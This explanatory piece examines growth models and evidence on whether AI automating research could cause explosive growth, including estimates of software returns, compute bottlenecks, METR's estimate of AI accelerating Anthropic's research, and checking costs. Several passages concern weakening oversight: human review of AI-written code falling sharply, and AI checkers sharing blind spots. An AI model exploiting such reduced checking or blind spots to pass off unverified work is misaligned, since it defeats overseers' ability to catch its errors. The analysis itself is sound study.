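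The dates are less reliable than the threshold. They count from the point when AI reaches the given shares of automation, so they exclude the time it takes to get there. They also assume investment rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. Lower investment would delay the singularity but not prevent it, because the threshold does not depend on the investment rate. Falling returns would be more serious, because the sum could then drop below 1 partway through the acceleration.

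Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a compatible result with a different model. Whether growth explodes depends on how far research and production have each been automated, and on the returns to knowledge. Enough automation of production is sufficient by itself, because when f(output) is 1 in the condition above, any further contribution from research raises the sum above 1.

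### How fast human tasks have to disappear

These thresholds assume that AI labour can make up for scarce human labour, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. But research has weak links too, and a laboratory with unlimited AI chemists may still wait for a few people to run its clinical trials. When σ is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that automating a fixed share of research tasks raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate, because the people doing the remaining tasks limit how fast research proceeds.

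Continuous automation helps more because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining research tasks each year (Jones and Tonetti's estimate for private business as a whole) and σ is 0.5, effective research effort grows by an extra 3.4 percent a year. At returns of 0.32, that adds 1.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which nearly doubles the post-war rate but does not cause explosive growth.

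Davidson and colleagues find that weak links do not prevent explosive growth if automation is fast enough. The ratio of human to automated tasks, (1−f)/f, has to fall at least (1−σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour rises. Automation then opens new tasks to the extra AI labour quickly enough that the remaining human tasks do not become an ever tighter limit.

In one example, a laboratory starts with people and AI each doing half the research tasks, σ is 0.5 and the number of people is constant. If computing power grows 2.5-fold and software becomes three times as efficient each year, roughly the recent trends, AI labour grows 7.5-fold a year. The ratio of human to automated tasks must then fall by a factor of 7.5^0.5, or 2.7, every year. AI would therefore have to do 73 percent of the tasks after one year, 88 percent after two and 95 percent after three. At σ = 0.3, it would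 have to do 80 percent after one year and almost 99 percent after three.

AI would therefore have to take over nearly half of the remaining human tasks in the first year. In the computer industry, which automated fastest of the sectors in Jones and Tonetti's data, the rate was 4.2 percent a year. Slower growth in AI labour would make the requirement easier to meet but would also slow the explosion. If AI labour only doubled each year, AI would need to do 59 percent of the tasks after one year and 74 percent after three.

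### What software research has returned so far

Researchers have studied r(software) more than the other two returns in Davidson and colleagues' condition, because software is the only part of the loop that could speed up without new factories. If computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, software progress accelerates only if r(software) is above 1.

Erdil and colleagues estimated it from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. For each version released between 2013 and 2024, they measured how much less computation it needed to match the playing strength of earlier versions. Efficiency mostly rose in small steps, with one large jump in 2020 when the developers added neural networks.

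Other estimates cover AI more directly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, look at language models and computer vision. Two reports from the research organisation Forethought, one by Eth and Davidson and one by Davidson and Houlden, also give values for software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these estimates and adds a new one.

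| Estimate | Field | r(software) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

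Most central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it. At a value of 0.83, each doubling of efficiency would take 15 percent longer than the one before. At 1.89, each would take 28 percent less time than the one before, so if the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into 3.6 years.

Longer data series might not settle the matter, because it is unclear what counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues ask whether chess research means the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who writes game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so the same progress implies much lower returns. They also find that adding a measure of research effort often fails to improve the fit to the data. Estimates that count only people overstate the returns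 to their effort, because the progress came partly from their growing supply of computing power for experiments.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard idea production function assumes that enough weaker researchers can replace an excellent one, so greater efficiency can substitute for greater talent. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord, who has a related worry, calls the process in these models an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

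Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is f, the share of research tasks that are automated. He holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, and assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

The tasks that people still do limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve. Even with unlimited AI labour, a laboratory could do at most 1/(1−f)^(1/(1−σ)) times as much research as its people could do alone, where f is the share of tasks AI does and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0.5, that is four times as much when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as much when it does 90 percent. Capability gains raise this limit, but without efficiency gains they only spread the same AI labour over more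 tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both kinds of progress, and the kind with lower returns sets the long-run pace.

Better software made running an AI system at a given level of performance about 2.5 times cheaper each year, a continuous growth rate in efficiency of 0.92. Research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, a rate of 0.86. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff gives estimated returns of 1.07.

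Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and how far each is automated. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that still needed people. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to more computing power. Software progress alone would shrink the human share of research by about 69 percent a year. With σ at 0.61, the condition requires a reduction of only 28 percent, so the returns to capability are 3.45.

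That apparently wide margin depends on whether METR's tests resemble AI research. METR chose the 96 tasks behind the estimate to test AI systems, so they are not a random sample of researchers' work. If long tasks make up a larger share of real research than of METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates less of that research. At the lower end of Tadepalli's range for this effect, returns to capability fall to about 1.4, still above the threshold of 1. They fall below 1 if research tasks also cannot substitute for each other at all.

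To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from plausible ranges. Software progress exploded in 49 percent of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37 percent, only capability in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends mostly on how wide the ranges are. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, because efficiency was lower than capability in 80 percent of draws.

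The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should therefore slow efficiency gains, and calculates that cutting their returns by 6 percent would be enough at the central estimate. But the estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52, so a cut of that size would offer little protection.

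Even the central value is doubtful, for two reasons. The staff growth figure covers the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025. Headcount also leaves out research that AI was already doing. If AI contributed much in those years, total research effort grew faster than 2.4-fold a year and the true returns were lower, possibly below 1.

The model also omits two things that could make an explosion more likely and one that could make it less likely. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient worker, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. It also excludes full automation of research by assuming that people always keep some tasks. Finally, it assigns all computing power to running AI researchers and none to the experiments they would need to test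 their ideas.

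## Experiment time and computing power as limits on research

Experiments can hold research back in two ways. Some need resources such as chips or laboratory space, and a laboratory with a bigger budget can run more of them at once. Chips, for example, are the main limit on testing new ways to train an AI model. Other experiments take time that no budget can shorten, which is the main limit on learning whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years. If each of these experiments depends on the result of the one before, they have to run in sequence.

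### When only thinking gets faster

Suppose researchers spend part of a project waiting for results and the rest thinking, planning and writing. If AI speeds up the thinking and the waiting stays the same, then

speed-up of the project = 1 / (waiting share + thinking share / speed-up of thinking)

If a one-year project is half waiting and half thinking, making the thinking ten times faster cuts the project to 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 0.55 years, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instant thinking would leave half a year of waiting, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2. The even split is only an illustration, and the speed-up depends heavily on it.

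| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It also matches the task model at σ = 0.5.

The economist Benjamin Jones made a broader version of the point in his 2025 work on AI in research and development. If slow research tasks limit the pace of the whole project, the gain from AI depends on both how many tasks it can do and how good it is at each. In the formula above, an AI that instantly does half the work doubles a project's speed, while one that does 80 percent of the work only three times as fast as people increases it by a factor of 2.1.

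### Fewer, simulated and parallel trials

AI could also reduce the waiting. If better judgement halved the number of experiments in the one-year project, waiting would fall to 0.25 years. Together with tenfold faster thinking, that would make the project 3.3 times as fast, whereas unlimited thinking speed alone would make it only twice as fast.

Running trials in parallel saves time but requires more trials. Suppose a chemist wants to find the best of 64 temperatures for a reaction, and each test takes a month and shows only whether the best temperature is higher or lower. Running one test at a time and halving the range after each takes six tests and six months. Running seven at once takes two months and 14 tests in total, and running 63 at once takes one month. The speed of the search then depends on the resources available for parallel tests, but the search can't take less than the month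 needed for a single test.

A simulation replaces a physical trial with a calculation, which reduces waiting but uses computing power. This works well when researchers know the rules that govern the system, as they do for the stresses on an aircraft wing. It works much less well for the effect of a new drug on a whole body, because the data for a good simulation would have to come from the same slow experiments it is supposed to replace.

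In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes asking how much additional intelligence adds to output, as economists do for workers and machines. Its returns diminish when other factors limit progress, such as data, human cooperation or the speed at which cells grow and animals age. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold speed-up. If waiting took up half of research time in biology, a tenfold speed-up would require cutting that waiting by at least 80 percent, even if thinking were instant.

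Amodei gives two reasons for thinking this is possible. Much of the progress in biology has come from a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and he believes that more talented researchers could have made them much sooner. He also argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need a lot of data to detect any benefit. Better drugs would shorten those trials, but doctors would still have to wait five years to see side effects that take that long to appear.

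### Eighty-eight hours and three to four years

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* That adds up to about 880,000 hours of work, or roughly a century for one agent working without a break. A computer could check the proof, so the agents did not have to wait for a physical experiment. However, the 88 hours may not include all the thinking behind the solution. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

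The day after OpenAI's announcement, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. According to the company, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. That is 300 to 400 times as long as the agents needed for Navier–Stokes, and designing the drug faster would not have shortened it.

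Long trials delay results but don't necessarily reduce the number that arrive each year. If drug companies started ten times as many trials each year, ten times as many would eventually finish each year, provided the companies could find enough patients, doctors and money. Delays slow progress more when each trial depends on the result of the one before. If every new version of a treatment builds on a four-year trial of the last one, ten versions take 40 years, however many laboratories take part.

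Ord objects that the growth models usually let new ideas raise research effort immediately. Delays from experiments also mean that research will speed up unevenly. Mathematics and software can speed up first, while medicine and crop breeding follow later because they depend on slow trials. A crop trial, for example, may take a whole growing season.

### Can researchers make up for scarce chips?

Most experiments in AI research are run on computers. For example, a team might change how a model learns, train a small version, and compare its scores with the old method's. Small runs can finish quickly, so the main constraint is how many the available chips can handle.

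Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra research labour can replace computing power for experiments. It could if better researchers chose their experiments more carefully and learned more from small ones. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers would still need to run large experiments to test them.

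The elasticity of substitution (σ) now describes how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments. The table shows how total research effort changes if computing power stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the research labour | Unlimited research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
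| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the rental price of computing power and how much of it the company used for experiments. If labs respond to cheaper computing power by using much more of it per employee, computing power and labor are good substitutes.

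The first version of the calculation uses labour and raw computing power as inputs. Each time computing became 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, labs used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee, so σ is 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could greatly speed up software progress without any new chips.

The second version replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive. If computing costs half as much but the largest model needs ten times more of it, a full-size test costs five times as much. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

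Both answers rest on the fact that labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. In the first version, computing was getting cheaper, so the shift towards it looks like substitution. In the second, experiments were getting more expensive relative to researchers, but labs still spent a larger share on them, which suggests that labs had no good substitute for experiments.

The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu did not have yearly data on computing for experiments, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate contains no separate information about experiments. In effect, it tests only whether labs with the same amount of training computing employ fewer people when wages are relatively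 high. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the share has changed much over time.

The first estimate of σ is based on better data but is less stable. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if computing prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar, but a value below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

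The difference determines whether software alone could produce an explosion. If σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, the returns to research (r) would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for an explosion, and every central estimate for software in the previous section is below 2.

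Labs also have to divide their chips between running AI researchers, running experiments and training the final model. With σ = 1 and equal weights, a lab whose researchers were all AI systems would do best to give equal computing power to the researchers and their experiments. An AI that learned to predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones would relax the limit, because each experiment would need fewer chips.

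### How much AI already speeds up one lab

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more recent evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure is an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

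Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also covers mostly tasks with clear answers. Overall, METR judges that progress on such tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

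Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine these two figures to estimate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution is a speed-up of 1.72. The estimate therefore depends on METR's judgement about the 80 percent, which outsiders cannot check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR could say that it had seen none that would prevent further acceleration.

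Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. (It would be exactly 3 if software normally supplied half of the progress.) Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
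2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labour must now be around 10.

A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of work in one day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because of the stepping-on-toes effect.

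Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. But such reports have exceeded other estimates before. The AI Futures Project cites an internal survey from April 2026 in which staff reported an average speed-up of 4, while a METR study found that AI made coding only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.55. He calculated that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

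Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code produced to estimate gains in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The gain is far smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job.

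Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI labour accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and METR's finding about training computing does not rule this out. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

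The distinction between AI labour and computing power matters for predicting growth, even if AI caused the extra spending on chips by making it worthwhile. Better software can multiply AI labour on existing chips, but more experiments usually require more chips. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result favours regulations that restrict computing power for research.

METR's estimate also bears on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. If software normally supplies half to two-thirds of progress, doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone could at most double research effort, which is too little. If the doubling is real, either labour replaces experiments more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, or Anthropic has expanded its experiments, or its researchers now choose them better. The lower estimate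 of 1.4 requires software to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is possible even at σ = 0.5, so the public evidence does not settle the disagreement.

AI is still relatively bad at choosing experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but lag far behind them at judging which goals to pursue. Lifland and colleagues expect this gap to close soon. One of their methods extrapolates the recent improvement in "research taste", roughly the ability to pick promising experiments, and predicts that AI researchers will be better than the best human ones by the end of 2027. Their earlier models gave a probability of less than 4 percent to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026, so they now have good reason to expect faster progress than before, but also to be cautious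 about the models' dates.

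## Human feedback, checking and adoption

AI systems learn partly from people which goals are worth pursuing. People also check much of what AI produces, and firms have to reorganise before they can make full use of it. All of this takes human time. In growth models, a shortage of training data slows the rise of the conversion rate, θ. Checking is modelled as a task that cheap machine work can't easily replace (σ below 1), and slow reorganisation delays the automation of tasks that machines can already do.

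### Learning from people at work

Developers train language models on existing text and then, in part, on human judgements. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a scoring model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. The scoring model can rate millions of answers, but people have to supply the original comparisons, and specialist work requires experts such as lawyers, doctors or bankers to make them.

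Paying specialists for data may be only a way to get started, according to Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*. Their model describes what happens once ordinary production supplies the data, as when self-driving cars record the trips they make. Each task i has a stock of data, D_i, which grows by one unit whenever a person or a machine produces one unit of the task. The data determine how many workers one unit of capital can replace:

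θ_i = c_i × D_i^η

Here c_i is how useful the data are for that task, and η, between 0 and 1, measures the returns to data. Their simulations use η = 0.2, so doubling the data raises θ by only 15 percent, and doubling θ takes 32 times as much data.

If all tasks are alike, people's share of tasks equals their share of the combined human and machine workforce:

1 − f = L / (L + θK)

With a fixed stock of capital, the human share can therefore fall only as fast as θ rises. A large initial stock of data can make automation fast at first, but automation later slows drastically. At η = 0.2, the total time elapsed must eventually grow 16-fold for the human share to halve. If people still did 10 percent of tasks after ten years, they would do 5 percent only after 160 years.

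Machines still take over almost everything eventually, as long as σ is at most 1/η, which is 5 in this example. When tasks are poor substitutes, the economy needs people to keep doing the tasks that machines do badly, and their work produces the missing data. Farboodi and colleagues write that labour "trains its own replacement". Wages rise at first, then stop rising. A low σ protected workers in the earlier task models because some tasks stayed human permanently, but here it ensures that data accumulate on every task.

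If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are, machines concentrate on the tasks with the most data, people keep doing some of the others, and wages rise without limit. If data from each task instead help with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, full automation follows at any σ, though not necessarily soon. For example, if software data mostly improve software, capital keeps flowing into software, and automation may take longer in the rest of the economy.

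Growth becomes explosive once people can also save and build more machines, because output then both pays for machines and generates data. This learning from experience, which the linear model lacked, makes growth explosive even when σ is below 1 and returns to data are low. But the explosion may take a very long time. With η at 0.2 and no wear on machines, a fully automated economy would take about 200 years to reach infinite output if it started at 3 percent annual growth, and about 30 years if it started at 20 percent.

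These results assume that data never go out of date. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), data lose value over time. If old tax returns become less useful whenever tax law changes, an economy with a fixed number of machines eventually collects just enough new data to replace the old. θ then stops rising, and people keep their remaining share of tasks.

Data also differ in quality. A recording of a lawyer giving advice does not show whether the advice was good. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that tasks with easily checked results may yield useful data faster, which would give those tasks a higher c_i.

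### When checking costs more than doing

Suppose a person can draft a contract for $100, and a lawyer needs $25 worth of time to check a draft written by AI.

| Cost of the AI draft | Draft plus check | Checking as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $75 | 33% |
| $5 | $30 | 83% |
| $0.50 | $25.50 | 98% |

A hundredfold fall in the cost of drafting a contract lowers its total cost by only two-thirds. If each check takes 15 minutes, a firm with 1,000 hours of lawyers' time can approve at most 4,000 contracts, however many it drafts.

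Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a growth model around this difference. It has two costs for each task:

cost of automating = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost of checking = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time before a mistake becomes visible. It can be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a start-up. A long delay makes checking expensive even if reading the output takes minutes, because the expert remains responsible until the result is known. Experienced people can spot problems earlier, but they charge more.

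In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker. It has the machine's work checked only when checking costs less than the firm is willing to spend to avoid mistakes. Machine work adds to effective labour only on tasks that meet both conditions. More computing power makes more tasks cheap enough to automate but does not lower the cost of checking them.

Catalini and colleagues call human checking the binding constraint on growth, but their equations do not cap output. They combine human checking with the rest of the work in a Cobb-Douglas function, where σ is 1. As long as people can check a constant share of tasks, unlimited machine work still produces unlimited output. Output would have a ceiling only if σ were below 1 or if each unit of output needed a fixed amount of checking, as in the contracts example.

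Firms can also skip the check. When a draft costs $0.50, this saves 98 percent of the total cost, and other people may bear much of the loss from any mistakes. Catalini and colleagues treat the resulting bad work as a leak because it uses real resources and looks like output but adds nothing that people can consume or invest.

In the linear model, this lowers the growth rate directly. In the earlier example with 3 percent growth, if a quarter of machine output were worthless, B would really be 0.3 instead of 0.4, and growth would fall to 1 percent. Official statistics might take years to show the difference.

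The supply of experts may shrink as well. People learn to recognise mistakes partly by doing routine work, so a law firm that automates all its junior work may later have too few senior lawyers to check the AI's output. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing that practice with realistic simulations and adding tools that make it easier to see what an AI system did. Firms would have to pay for simulated practice, whereas junior work earned them money, so each firm may leave training the next generation to its competitors.

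### What AI checkers need

AI could remove most of this limit if it could check other AI. The checkers would have to make different mistakes from the system they check, so adding more of them is not enough.

Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 10 percent of its work, and each AI checker catches 90 percent of the mistakes it can recognise. If the checkers' errors are independent, one checker leaves mistakes in 1 percent of the work and two leave them in 0.1 percent. If half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that all the systems share, one checker leaves 5.5 percent, two leave just over 5 percent, and no number of checkers could get it below 5 percent. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be common because AI systems learn from similar data. This concern is strongest when a model checks its own work.

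A proof checker such as Lean does not inherit the blind spots of the AI that wrote a mathematical proof, because it applies fixed logical rules to every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but this takes much less work than checking a long proof.

Software is harder to check because a program can pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw. Medical and legal judgements are harder still. A patient may get worse after good treatment or recover after bad treatment, and doctors rarely learn what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers may disagree about what a good settlement is. An AI checker can catch a wrong dose or an invented precedent, but judging the decision itself requires reliable records of outcomes, which sometimes take years to collect. Someone also has to accept liability when the checker is wrong.

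Automatic checking, where it works, also eases the shortage of human feedback. An AI system can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that pass, without a person judging each one. AI can therefore improve quickly at mathematics and programming, while its progress in other kinds of work still depends on expert opinions.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming provides the best current evidence on how far checking limits output, because software companies record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included many people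 whose AI use left no trace.

The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
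| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage, from 180 percent for commits to 30 percent for releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by modeling each stage as a production function that combines the previous stage's output with the effort needed to review and assemble it. The pattern fits a σ of 0.25. At that value, the weak-link formula implies that unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent if code made up half of that stage's inputs.

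This calculation assumes that human effort at the later stages stays fixed, although developers who write less code could spend more time reviewing it. Developers also chose whether to adopt the AI tools, but adopting two non-AI tools had very little effect on output, so it is less likely that the gains just reflect busy periods. The estimate for releases covers fewer developers than the other estimates because it includes only those who had published a release shortly before adopting.

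*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked developers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

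He et al. estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, relative to coworkers' output in the same months. They attribute a 1.5-fold increase to adoption and continued use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but the most productive developers may also have chosen to use AI more.

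The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is compatible with the small increase in releases because the studies measure different stages. Both cover pull requests, which rose 2.5-fold in one study and 2.1-fold in the other, but He and colleagues did not count releases. A team can make twice as many changes, keep nearly all of them, and still publish new versions only slightly more often, with more changes in each.

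A stable reversal rate is also weak evidence that the extra changes were useful. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The marketplace data don't cover improvements to existing apps or to software that companies write for themselves, so they may leave out much of the benefit.

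The company also changed its review process as it doubled its output. Pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 percent. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but counting reversed changes would not reveal security flaws or code that becomes difficult to maintain.

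Human review is also declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per line on pull requests with traceable AI use as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on other pull requests. Some reviewers may be working more efficiently, but a drop this large suggests that organisations are partly avoiding the checking limit by checking less.

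### The productivity J-curve

New technology often requires firms to reorganise, for example by replacing a review process. In a 2021 paper on the productivity J-curve, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. Firms spend time and money on training, new procedures and better data. Statisticians count the workers involved as an input but mostly do not count what they create as an investment.

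Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year, and for three years ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Actual productivity doesn't fall, because the redesign work is worth 10 units a year that the output figures leave out. When the redesign is finished, output rises to 115. Measured productivity is now 28 percent above its low point and 15 percent above where it started. About 3.5 of those 15 points are an ordinary return on the 30 units the firm invested, at the 11.7 percent used earlier. The real improvement is therefore about 11.5 percent, less than either measured gain.

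The J-curve is therefore partly a measurement problem and partly a real delay. It can explain why impressive AI systems might have little visible effect on productivity at first. However, productivity would also look weak if AI were not very useful, so economists need separate evidence that firms are making these hidden investments to support the theory.

The company that He and colleagues studied shows the delay on a small scale. Output hardly changed when the company announced its target, rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and was close to double only in the tenth month. This was a favourable case because the company did not limit spending on AI tools.

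Growth models can represent the delay by separating what AI can do from how widely firms use it. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the increase in the automated share f depends on the share of tasks that AI can affect, the share of cases in which firms actually use it, and the share of that use that replaces work instead of assisting a worker. If AI can affect 60 percent of tasks, firms use it in half of the cases, and half of that use replaces work, f rises by only 15 percentage points.

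The model also treats a contract reviewed with AI and one reviewed without it as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Firms that adopt AI slowly therefore hold back total output. In practice, many customers could move to a cheaper competitor, which would reduce this effect and pressure slow firms to adopt.

The speed of adoption can matter as much as the technology. If machines could already do every task but firms automated only 10 percent of the remaining work each year, it would take 22 years to automate 90 percent. At 30 percent a year, it would take six and a half years. Such lags delay growth but do not permanently limit it.

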